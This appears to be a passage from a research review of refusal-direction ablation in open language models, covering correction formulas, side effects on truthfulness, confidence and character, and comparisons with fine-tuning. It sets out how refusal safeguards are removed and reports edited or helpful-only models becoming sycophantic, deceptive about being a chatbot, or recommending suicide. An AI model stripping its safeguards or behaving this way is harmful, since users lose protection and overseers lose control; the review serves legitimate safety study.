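Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, come closest to measuring the overlap. They trained a direction that made Llama 3 8B give false answers, then steered against it. At the highest steering strength, accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, but the share of harmful requests the model answered also rose, from 0.8% to 74.8%. Some attention heads contributed to both false answers and refusals. Sharing heads is a weaker form of overlap than sharing a direction, because one head can write along many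 directions.

Steering towards truth weakened refusal, yet researchers have also measured lower TruthfulQA scores after removing refusal. Overlap between the truth and refusal directions can't alone explain both findings, unless the two sets of experiments involve different kinds of truthfulness. If the directions had a positive cosine, steering towards truth would strengthen refusal. A negative cosine would explain why it weakened refusal, but then ablating refusal should push the model towards truth.

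### The wrong zero point

Ablation sets the component along a direction to zero, but training doesn't guarantee that zero corresponds to the absence of the behaviour. Suppose harmless prompts average 5 along the refusal direction and harmful prompts average 9. Ablation moves the harmful average by 9 and the harmless average by 5, so harmless prompts move further than the gap of 4 between the two groups, even though they needed no change.

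Marshall and colleagues correct this by measuring from the average harmless activation, μ₋, instead of from zero. They write x as μ₋ + (x − μ₋) and remove the component along r̂ from the second part only:

x′ = μ₋ + (x − μ₋) − r̂r̂ᵀ(x − μ₋) = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + r̂r̂ᵀμ₋

This is the ordinary ablation formula plus a constant, so it is affine in x, not linear. In the example, the constant restores a component of 5, so the average harmful prompt moves from 9 to 5 and the average harmless prompt stays at 5. Adding α(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ is the average harmful activation, sets the component to any chosen level regardless of the prompt, with an α of 0 giving 5 and an α of 1 giving 9.

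A wrong zero point also makes overlap worse. With a cosine of 0.3 between the refusal and truth directions, the average truth component changes as follows:

| Prompts | Plain ablation | Affine correction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (average 5) | −1.5 | 0 |
| Harmful (average 9) | −2.7 | −1.2 |

If a side effect on ordinary text comes from setting the component along the direction to zero, setting it to its harmless average instead should remove the side effect. Marshall and colleagues found that plain ablation made a recurrent network from the RWKV family output strings of numbers and word fragments, but the network wrote coherent text when they used the harmless average. In Llama 3 8B, plain ablation barely affected harmless answers, but Arditi and colleagues had chosen their direction partly because removing it had little effect on them.

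Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, worked out exactly what happens when ablation is applied only after the last layer. At that point the model merely rescales the activation and converts it into a score for each word in its vocabulary. Let h be the activation, u the direction, d the number of dimensions, ℓ the original scores, and f the scores that u itself produces. Apart from a positive scaling factor, which doesn't change the ranking, the new scores are

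ℓ − √d · cos(h, u) · f

Ablation therefore always pushes the same words up or down, and the cosine between h and u determines how hard.

Last-layer activations all point in roughly the same direction, which Dang and Ngo call the common mode. If u overlaps with it, the cosine between u and the activations is far from zero even on harmless text. When the intervention shifts word scores by more than their normal spread, the same few words score highest at every step and the text becomes repetitive.

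Their remedy is to remove the common mode from the direction before ablating. If m̂ is a unit vector along the average harmless activation, the new direction is

u′ = u − (m̂ᵀu)m̂, rescaled to length 1

The average harmless activation now has a cosine of about zero with the direction. In Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the share of answers that collapsed into repetition from 50% to 1%. The researchers also measured the percentage of answers to 100 harmless instructions that changed substantially:

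| Model | Overlap with common mode | Plain ablation | Affine correction | Centred direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.03 | 30.2 | 29.5 | 30.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.32 | 87.5 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 45.8 | 72.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.44 | 44.2 | 71.7 | 25.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 73.2 | 72.2 | 32.8 |

In the four models with high overlap, centring preserved 12 to 40 percentage points more harmless answers than plain ablation. In the four with low overlap (the table shows only one), the difference was at most 5 points. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since centring should help more when the overlap is high.

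Centring also preserved more answers than the affine correction, by 39 to 46 points, in the last three models in the table. The affine correction gives every text the same component along the original direction, so harmless texts with components of 4 and 6 both end up at 5. Centring keeps the variation along the common mode. In the two Llama models, the affine correction even changed more harmless answers than plain ablation. This may be partly because Dang and Ngo computed the harmless average at the end of the prompt but applied it to every token of the answer, where the right average may be different.

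Many answers still changed after centring, although a change in wording doesn't necessarily make an answer worse. The study also covers only the last layer, whereas refusal experiments usually ablate at every layer, and Marshall and colleagues designed their correction for a layer near the middle. We therefore don't know how much of the damage from ordinary refusal ablation comes from the zero point.

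### A shared signal for caution

Two behaviours may have separate directions that overlap because they are not perpendicular, or they may share a single direction. For example, safety training might teach a model a general caution that makes it refuse harmful requests and hedge when an answer is doubtful. No adjustment to the removed direction could then reduce the refusals without also reducing the hedging.

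If this hypothesis is right, ablating the refusal direction should also reduce other cautious behaviour, in much the same way across models. Conversely, ablating a direction computed only from hedged and unhedged answers to harmless questions should reduce refusals of harmful requests, though nobody appears to have tried this.

The best evidence for a shared signal concerns two kinds of refusal. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four similar requests: an unanswerable one, a harmful one, and an acceptable version of each. For example, the unanswerable request might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and the harmful one for a real person's private number. The researchers computed one direction for "I don't know" refusals and another for safety refusals, in three chat models and in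 versions of them with extra refusal training.

At the layer where the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals were most similar, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79. They were computed with different sets of harmless prompts, so the similarity can't come from subtracting the same average twice. Probes trained on safety refusals correctly identified 80–86% of the knowledge cases, but probes trained on knowledge refusals correctly identified only 58–63% of the safety cases. Most of the difference between the two kinds of refusal appeared in the last layers. The shared part of the directions promoted words such as "sorry", while the remainder separated words about availability from words about law and privacy.

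Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. This conclusion covers only refusal, not caution in general, because every example was a refusal. They added the directions but did not remove them, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of refusal depends on the part the directions share.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* breaks the "I don't know" direction in a small Qwen3 model into features for refusal openings, apologies, official-sounding language and hedging. Steering the model against this direction turned most refusals into confident wrong answers but left correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control whether the model attempts an answer. Removing such a direction could make a model less truthful without destroying any of its knowledge, because the model would guess where it used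 to decline.

Other evidence counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which removing the refusal direction makes a model less cautious in general. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a Qwen model both used fewer words of doubt after the removal. But the Qwen model became more confident and the Gemma model became less confident, whereas a general loss of caution should have made both more confident. The drop in words of doubt could occur because refusals and expressions of doubt share a style of wording, even if they don't share an underlying caution.

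### Changes in later layers

The calculations above give the effect of an edit at one layer. Later layers process the edited activation through nonlinear functions, which can create new differences. This is why Wollschläger and colleagues tested refusal directions for representational independence as well as orthogonality.

If later layers cause a side effect, the component along the affected direction should be nearly unchanged at the edited layer and change in later ones. Restoring its original values in those later layers should undo the side effect. The cosine between two directions at a single layer can't show whether later layers are the cause. According to *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), a persona direction that suppresses refusal had a cosine with the refusal direction of only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Later layers may be amplifying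 a small effect, but a strong enough push along the persona direction would also lower the refusal component directly.

Later layers can also hide damage by compensating for what was removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measures this by ablating one layer and adding up the changes in what each later layer contributes to the model's answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to single attention heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's lead over a wrong one, and ablating it lowers the lead by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. If the lead falls by more than 0.5, later parts have performed worse, which the paper calls downstream breakage.

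This compensation looks like a reaction to damage, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it is already there beforehand. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, found the one or two neurons that carried about half of the answer, and varied their signal gradually. Let λ be 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. The contribution of a later component was then close to a straight line:

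E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. A component with a negative γ is called a counterweight because it normally opposes the signal. Suppose the signal contributes 10 to the correct answer, and a counterweight with γ = −2 and no contribution of its own subtracts 2, for a total of 8. Removing the signal also removes the counterweight's opposition, so the total falls to 0. The measured loss is therefore 8 instead of 10. The model seems to have repaired 2, but the counterweight followed the same rule throughout.

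Of the 81 later directions examined, 68 followed the rule, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the directions were chosen for having output words related to truth or falsity.

Projecting to zero can be a drastic change on this scale. In the refusal example, a harmful prompt starts at 9 (λ = 1) and the harmless average is 5 (λ = −1). Setting the component to 0 gives λ = −3.5, well past the harmless level. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response was linear only between λ = −1 and λ = 1 and levelled off outside that range. Compensation may therefore be hard to predict after plain ablation, even in a model that follows the rule. They studied judgements of fact, and nobody appears to have made the same measurement for a refusal direction.

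A removed behaviour can also reappear as the model writes its answer. When Dang and Ngo ablated the centred direction in Gemma 2 9B, 116 of its 240 answers to harmful requests no longer opened with a refusal but still went on to deflect, for instance by saying that the subject was harmful. The edit changed only the last layer's output, so the earlier layers still processed each request as usual.

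## Truthfulness after refusal is removed

The most frequently replicated side effect of removing refusal is a lower score on TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong. *When Should LLMs Abstain* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models reproduce common misconceptions. For example, if asked what happens when you swallow gum, a model should answer that it passes through your digestive system, not that it takes seven years to digest. Models without the refusal direction do somewhat worse on these questions, but their scores on most other benchmarks barely change. The models may have lost some knowledge, or they may still have it but repeat popular falsehoods more readily.

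### A benchmark close to refusal

Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, subjects that also come up in requests that models refuse. In one question, the user asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unedited Llama 3 8B replied that the government does not lie about this and that there is no conclusive evidence of alien ships. The edited model also mentioned the lack of definitive proof, but instead of correcting the premise, it suggested why governments might hide the truth, such as to avoid panic.

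The main scores come from a multiple-choice version, in which the model writes nothing. Software computes how probable the model finds each listed answer, and the score for a question is

score = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false))

where P(true) and P(false) are the total probabilities of the true and the false answers. If these are 0.03 and 0.02, the score is 0.6. A fall of three points in the average therefore means that some probability has moved towards false answers, not that 3% of the answers have changed from right to wrong.

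### Scores before and after removal

The table shows how scores changed, in percentage points, in the largest model Arditi and colleagues tested from each family. MMLU contains exam questions from 57 subjects, ARC contains school science questions, and GSM8K contains mathematical word problems.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
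| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The average effect was larger across all 13 models than in these alone. TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points, with an average of 3.2, and the largest model in every family lost the least. Most changes on the other benchmarks were small enough that they could be due to chance. The main exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU.

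Size gave no such protection in the later models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested. They compared the usual difference-in-means direction with one they had found by optimisation:

| Model | Unedited | Difference in means ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
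| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered truthfulness scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points. Removing the optimised direction also lowered every model's score, by 1.8 to 4.4 points. These drops were about 40% smaller on average, though only 10% smaller in Qwen2.5 3B. Removing either direction stopped refusals about equally well, so part of the drop in truthfulness depends on which direction the researcher removes.

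Truthfulness also fell in a practical application. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court uses language models to translate and summarise legal documents, but models sometimes refuse when a ruling describes violent or sexual crimes. To prevent this, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) removed refusal from Llama 3.3 70B in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*. The model's TruthfulQA score fell from 71.5 to 64.4, while its scores on MMLU and tests of everyday reasoning and instruction-following changed by at most 0.7 points. TruthfulQA fell even though the procedure had searched for an edit that changed the model's predictions as little as possible.

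*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) reports smaller falls on TruthfulQA, from 62.9 to 60.2 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 55.0 to 50.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Scores also fell on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises hateful text, from 83.4 to 68.4 in Qwen and from 84.9 to 83.0 in Llama. Both models lost about 4 points on a test of everyday moral judgement, while their GSM8K scores rose slightly. The damage therefore seems concentrated on sensitive subjects rather than on truth in particular, although results on a test of social bias improved in Qwen and worsened in Llama.

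TruthfulQA scores also fell, by 2.9 to 17.0 points, when Kabir and Tiganj removed refusals through further training, so ablation isn't the only method that lowers them. However, some of that training damaged the models broadly. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that Llama 2 13B's TruthfulQA score fell by 2.2 points after an edit that reshapes activations instead of deleting a direction, but the same edit lowered its GSM8K score by 6.6 points.

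### Lost knowledge or a change in what the model says

Mahmoud and colleagues define a hallucination as false or misleading content from a model that has access to the correct facts. If removing refusal causes hallucinations in this sense, the model should still do well on tests of knowledge. The stable MMLU and ARC scores are good evidence that the model keeps its general knowledge, but those benchmarks test few popular misconceptions.

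The most direct test comes from an unaffiliated author's 2026 forum posts. They are weaker evidence than the papers above because the author made only one careful edit per model family, and the forum's automatic filter rejected the main post under a rule against text written with the help of language models.

The author removed refusal from Qwen3.5-27B, using Arditi and colleagues' method to choose the direction. A linear probe distinguished true statements from false ones with a score of 0.873 before the edit and 0.867 after it. The author also paired the best true answer with the best false one for 790 TruthfulQA questions. The model gave the true answer the higher probability for 49.9% of the questions before the edit and 46.3% after it. The author concludes that the model still represents the truth internally but states it less often.

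The probe result is compatible with this conclusion but doesn't establish it. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, as Elazar and colleagues showed with BERT. It may also have learned to recognise the style of true answers, which it could still do if the edit had damaged the model's knowledge. A more convincing test would be to instruct the edited model to be sceptical of popular beliefs, which should restore much of its score if the knowledge is intact.

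Like Qwen, Llama 3.1 8B had a stable probe and shifted towards false answers, but the shift was smaller. The probe was also stable in Yi 1.5 9B and Gemma 2 9B, but their answers showed no clear change.

### Format, fluency and careless editing

The fall in truthfulness scores could be due to the multiple-choice format. Turner and Kurzeja showed that simple tricks are enough to get about two thirds of the questions right without reading them. For example, one question asks what happens if you stare at your reflection in a lake. Several of the wrong answers involve falling in or drowning, so the odd one out, that nothing happens, is probably right.

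This flaw makes TruthfulQA a poorer measure of truthfulness, but the edited and unedited models are tested on the same answers, so it could explain the fall in score only if the edit also made models worse at exploiting such patterns. The forum author's version with two answers per question has no cluster of similar answers to exploit, and Qwen and Llama still scored lower on it after the edit.

Format is a more plausible explanation for Gemma 2 9B, which lost 8.3 points in the experiment by Wollschläger and colleagues but showed no clear change in the two-answer version. But the two scores also differ in sensitivity, because the multiple-choice score changes with any shift in probability, while the two-answer score changes only when the model's preference flips. Gemma's preference for true answers did weaken slightly on average. The two experiments also edited the model separately, so they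 may have removed different directions.

Another possibility is that the edit makes models favour fluent text, since popular falsehoods are often catchier than the truth. To test this, the forum author measured how strongly a model preferred the true answer to each question:

margin = log p(true)/n(true) − log p(false)/n(false)

Here p is the probability of an answer and n its number of tokens. If the margin falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the model still prefers the true answer, but less strongly. The average change was −0.113 in Qwen and −0.082 in Llama. A regression that adjusted for differences in length, word frequency and fluency between the paired answers gave almost the same estimates, −0.120 and −0.083. Fluency was measured with GPT-2, an older model.

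Fluency in this narrow sense is therefore not the cause, but the three controls don't measure how familiar a whole claim is. Misconceptions are familiar because people keep repeating them, so on this benchmark it would be hard to tell a model that has come to favour familiar claims from one that has become more inclined to say something false.

The fall might also come from careless editing. Some publicly shared models use a direction chosen by rule of thumb, with no check on what else it changes. The forum author expected carelessness to explain about three quarters of the loss in one such version of Qwen3.5-27B, and compared it with a carefully edited version:

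| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | TruthfulQA | Refusals on 39 test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.4 | 35 |
| Careless edit | 51.3 | 7 |
| Careful edit | 52.2 | 0 |

Careful editing recovered only about 0.9 of the 7.0 points lost. It also removed refusals more completely, so the recovery did not come from leaving more refusal in place. Arditi and colleagues and Wuhrmann and colleagues also found losses after careful edits, so careless editing is unlikely to be the main cause. The optimised directions of Wollschläger and colleagues show that the choice of direction still matters, but the usual checks on harmless prompts don't seem to identify the least damaging one.

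Comparisons between publicly shared models can also mislead, because the two versions may differ in more than the edit. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* retracts an earlier finding that removing refusal also removed doubt. The finding was traced to a pair of models that had been compressed with different software. The carefully edited models avoid this problem, but none of these studies appears to report TruthfulQA scores after ablating a random direction. The stable scores on other benchmarks make general damage unlikely, but they only partly replace that control.

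### False claims in free answers

Multiple-choice tests don't show what a model would write on its own, and they don't let it decline to answer. *When Should LLMs Abstain* treats abstaining as a decision to measure separately, because a score based only on accuracy can reward guessing. Two experiments measured false claims in free answers. In one, the forum author had models answer the TruthfulQA questions in their own words. In the other, Kabir and Tiganj asked models about things that don't exist and counted how often they accepted them as real.

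| Test | Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one false claim (forum author) | Qwen3.5-27B | 18.6 | 30.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2 | 47.7 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Accepts something nonexistent (Kabir and Tiganj) | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.8 | 75.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 12.5 |

Kabir and Tiganj provide the stronger evidence, which supports a change in Qwen but not in Llama. Llama 3.1 8B's results moved in opposite directions in the two experiments. Its score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA had also fallen more than Qwen2.5 7B's, so that score is a poor guide to how often a model will make things up.

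In the forum experiment, the author wrote down the predictions in advance, with Gemma as the control, and counted a claim as false only if two AI judges agreed. In Qwen, 115 answers went from truthful to false and 20 went the other way, which is far too lopsided to be chance. But both judges came from the same model family, and they agreed only moderately with human raters.

Longer answers could explain part of the rise, because an answer counts as false if it contains even one false claim. If each claim has a 4% chance of being false, an answer with five claims has an 18% chance (1 − 0.96⁵) of containing a falsehood, and one with nine claims has a 31% chance. A model could therefore produce the whole rise in Qwen by making more claims, without becoming less accurate per claim. The forum author's checks don't address this, and a member of the Swiss court's IT staff did find the edited Llama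 more verbose.

Much of the rise in Qwen came from invented details in otherwise correct answers. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the unedited model replied that no composer is recorded, while the edited one confidently named the wrong person. The edited Llama made a different kind of error when it accepted a false premise about UFOs, and the two kinds may not have the same cause.

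A change in disposition best explains the Qwen results, where both multiple-choice and free answers became less truthful while scores on knowledge tests held steady. The evidence for this is mixed for Llama and weak for Gemma. Overlap between the refusal and truth directions might explain why the models differ.

Removing refusal can also make a model's output more faithful. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that their edited model left out or softened sensitive details in 3.7% of summaries, compared with 12.3% for the original. The result is tentative because AI judges disagreed about what counted as softening and the two models wrote summaries of different lengths. Keeping such details fits Mahmoud and colleagues' definition of truthfulness, which includes not withholding information unnecessarily.

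A clearer counterexample comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which tested whether models could report a concept that researchers had inserted into their activations. Partly ablating the refusal direction made these reports more accurate in all five models, while ablating a random direction usually did not. Accuracy, measured as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, rose at the best settings by 14.6 percentage points in OLMo 3.1 32B and 58.2 in Gemma 3 27B, although the average gain at one fixed ablation strength was negligible in OLMo. Safety training may have taught these models to deny noticing anything unusual inside themselves, and if so, weakening refusal would let them report it.

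## Decisions, confidence and character after refusal is removed

TruthfulQA includes questions that resemble requests models refuse, so a lower score after an edit may partly reflect the loss of refusal. If a task never triggers refusals, any systematic difference between the original and the edited model is a side effect. Aleksander Fafuła used such a task in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (July 2026), in which models bet on whether shares will rise or fall.

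### Bets on Warsaw shares

Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund staffed by language models. In the experiment, a model playing the research director read four analysts' briefs and a debate about a company, then bet on whether the company's share price would rise or fall. It also listed the main risks, rated its confidence from 0 to 1, and wrote a one-sentence "confession" arguing against its own decision. Weekly price movements are close to a coin flip, so a consistent difference between two models that read the same material should reflect inclination rather than skill.

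The study compared the developers' versions of two mixture-of-experts models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, with versions from which the same outside editor had removed refusal. Each of the four models made five decisions a week on each of 60 companies for 18 weeks, or 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. The original models never refused. The table shows how the edited models differed from the originals, with 95% intervals for the share of bets on a rise.

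| Measure | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise (percentage points) | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Concessive words per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |

Only the increase in bets on a rise confirms a prediction that Fafuła registered before the experiment. A second prediction was that the edited models would less often report a confidence of 0.45 or below, but all four models almost never reported confidence that low. The third was that the edited models would express less doubt in their confessions. Fafuła compiled the list of doubt words after the run and therefore treats this result as exploratory, along with the results on average confidence and length.

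The increase in optimism is consistent. In both families, the edited model bet on a rise more often than the original in 16 of the 18 weeks, and on average it did so in both rising and falling markets. Both versions were given the same evidence, so the main Warsaw index's 15.4% gain over the period can't explain the difference. Better judgement can't explain it either, because the edited Gemma earned more than the original when the market rose but less when it fell, and no model beat holding the index.

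It is less clear what the optimism represents. Fafuła suggests that it could be a more general positivity or agreeableness, but testing this would require a task outside finance. The experiment covered only one role in one language (Polish) and had no version with a random direction removed. The models' editor has also not fully published the editing method. The results therefore show that these edits changed the models' decisions, but not that the refusal direction itself represents caution about share prices.

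### Stated confidence and words of doubt

The same kind of edit raised stated confidence in Qwen and lowered it in Gemma, which Fafuła considers the most surprising result. However, the rise is more than 13 times as large as the fall, and the fall could have a simpler cause.

If p is the share of bets on a rise, and u and d are a model's average confidence in bets on a rise and on a fall, its overall average is

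pu + (1 − p)d

The edit increased p by 0.122 in Gemma, which changes this average by 0.122(u − d) if u and d stay the same. If Gemma were only 0.07 less confident about rises than about falls, the new mix of bets alone would lower its average by about 0.008. A change in the mix can't explain all of the 0.109 increase in Qwen's average. Qwen's p rose by 0.074 and u − d can't exceed 1, so the mix could add at most 0.074.

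Some evidence suggests that Gemma's confidence fell slightly. The share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%, a little more than the mix of bets alone could produce, but Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data. There is therefore good evidence that removing refusal affects confidence differently in different models, but weaker evidence for a true reversal.

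Stated confidence also changed without a matching change in how stable the decisions were. When a model faced the same decision again, it reversed its bet about as rarely after the edit as before. The edited Gemma gave slightly lower confidence ratings but was just as consistent. A model's confidence rating could therefore be a misleading guide to how firmly it will act.

The drop in uncertainty words is partly due to longer confessions, which lower the number of such words per 100 even if the model uses just as many. For length alone to produce the drop, the original confession would have had to average about 11 words in Gemma and about 4 in Qwen. A confession could plausibly be 11 words long but hardly 4, so the added length may account for much of the drop in Gemma but not in Qwen.

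Both edited models also used more concessive words, such as "although" and "despite". When Fafuła counted these together with the uncertainty words, the total rose in Gemma, from 4.47 to 4.90 per 100 words, and fell in Qwen, from 4.74 to 3.57. Whether the edited Gemma hedges less depends on whether concessive words count as hedges. Admitting ignorance also needs its own test, because *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can be steered towards or away from it along a separate direction.

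The edit also made Qwen choose a one-week horizon less often, for about 55% of its bets instead of about 95%. Gemma chose one week almost every time, both before and after the edit. General damage probably didn't cause the changes in Qwen, because the edited version followed the output instructions as well as the original did. Gemma's answers did become somewhat less precise. It was supposed to name a concrete event that would change its mind, and the share of answers with a specific price or level fell from 95% to 85%.

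### Effects across many behaviours

*SteeringSafety*, a 2025 benchmark by Siu, Crispino and colleagues, extended for a 2026 conference, covers a much wider range of behaviour than share bets, which measure a few dispositions in one setting. Its 18 datasets cover nine areas, including refusal, hallucination, bias, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral judgement. The main models tested were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, all from 2024.

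The researchers intervened on refusal, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias, and then measured the side effects. They compared five methods: plain ablation of the difference in means, the affine correction that Marshall and colleagues proposed, and three methods that add a vector, each computing it differently.

They call unintended changes entanglement and measure it as

E = √((1/n) Σ (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)²)

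where yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the scores on dataset i before and after the intervention, and n is the number of datasets outside the targeted area. Squaring gives more weight to large changes. If one of ten scores changes by 0.30, E is about 0.095, but if all ten change by 0.03, E is only 0.03. The measure also counts improvements and losses alike, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that a model got worse.

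Reasoning was almost unaffected, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most, by an average of more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Some individual effects were much larger, with scores for social behaviour falling by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26%, and interventions against hallucination shifted political opinions by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left.

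When Siu and colleagues suppressed refusal, nearly every score changed except the one for a set of expert-level exam questions. The most consistent effects were increases in sycophancy and in "user retention", which means trying to build a friendship with the user, often by being untruthful about what the chatbot is. Effects on moral judgement and agreement with toxic statements were severe in Llama and negligible in Qwen. Removing refusal therefore seems to change how a model relates to its users more reliably than it changes its moral judgement.

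Some side effects may come from setting the component to the wrong zero point. For refusal, affine correction achieved more of the intended effect per unit of entanglement than plain ablation did, with ratios of 7.9 versus 6.7 in Llama and 9.7 versus 4.6 in Qwen. The zero-point explanation predicts this result, but the benchmark applied affine correction at one layer and plain ablation at all of them, so editing fewer layers might have reduced the side effects just as well.

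The percentages for social behaviour are also less precise than they look. Each behaviour had about 110 test prompts, the models could write only 64 tokens per answer, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Siu and colleagues advise treating these figures as trends. They also did not test random directions for comparison, so some of the changes may come from disturbing the model along any direction.

Changing an unrelated behaviour can also have side effects on refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that steering Qwen2.5 7B to be more concise made jailbreaks succeed more often. Removing one direction from the steering vector corrected this, and the model still became more concise. At least some of these side effects are therefore avoidable.

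### Models trained to answer everything

Developers can also produce a model that doesn't refuse by never training it to refuse. These helpful-only models get the usual assistant training with refusals removed from the data, and are then rewarded for answering every request. Unlike ablation, this training gives the model practice in writing harmful answers.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) tested OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o on 44 questions that might draw out malicious or illegal suggestions. The model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. In about half of these, it recommended suicide to a user who had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life. Most of the rest were reckless instructions for dangerous activities and unsolicited insults.

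The misalignment was confined to these few areas, unlike the emergent misalignment that follows training on insecure code. The model had learned to write cruel insults and self-harm instructions on request, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it generalised this behaviour to users who had asked for neither. If they are right, the misalignment came from what the model learned to write rather than from the absence of refusal, so ablating a model's refusal direction need not cause the same problem.

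Fine-tuning the helpful-only model on harmless answers written by people raised its misalignment score to up to three times its original level. Its bad answers were mostly of the same kinds as before, and it remained coherent. The standard GPT-4o showed misalignment after such training only when it had also become incoherent. Wang and colleagues did not investigate whether other slightly misaligned models behave like the helpful-only one.

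When the researchers fine-tuned both versions of GPT-4o on deliberately bad advice, both became broadly misaligned to a similar degree. For o3-mini, a reasoning model, they instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for some of them. Rewarding bad advice made the helpful-only o3-mini substantially more misaligned than the standard version. The researchers suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers.

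This training also affected the character the models adopted. In its chain of thought, the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After being rewarded for bad advice, models sometimes described themselves as someone else, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona". This change came from the rewards, so it doesn't show that helpful-only training alone leaves a model without a stable character.

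Further training can also repair such damage. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment from a model made misaligned by insecure code. For the helpful-only GPT-4o, however, training on correct advice written by a model lowered the misalignment score or left it about the same, while training on harmless human-written answers could raise it, possibly because they differ more from what the model would write itself. In a related experiment, having GPT-4o lightly rewrite human answers before training reduced both misalignment and incoherence.

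### Removing a direction compared with fine-tuning

In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) applied both approaches to each of three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested the models on general tasks and on defensive security work, such as repairing vulnerable code. The table shows average scores out of 1.

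| Version | General tasks | Security tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Random direction removed | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary instructions | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuned not to refuse security tasks | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Removing the refusal direction changed these scores little more than removing a random direction did. Fine-tuning raised them considerably, and fewer refusals explain only part of the gain. The original models refused 17% of the security tasks, so full marks on all of those would have raised the score only from 0.46 to 0.63. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.87, so most of the gain must come from something the models learned. The training examples covered the same kinds of task, so the models may have learned security knowledge or just the style of answer that the automatic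 scoring rewarded.

The small gain from removing the direction is not reliable either. In a pilot with fewer prompts, the same intervention lowered the security score in all three models, by 0.08 to 0.12. Together, the two experiments give no clear evidence that removing the direction uncovers or destroys this skill.

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions alone raised the models' compliance from 3 to about 9 of 30 harmful requests. Cao and colleagues often saw benign fine-tuning weaken refusal in their much larger study too.

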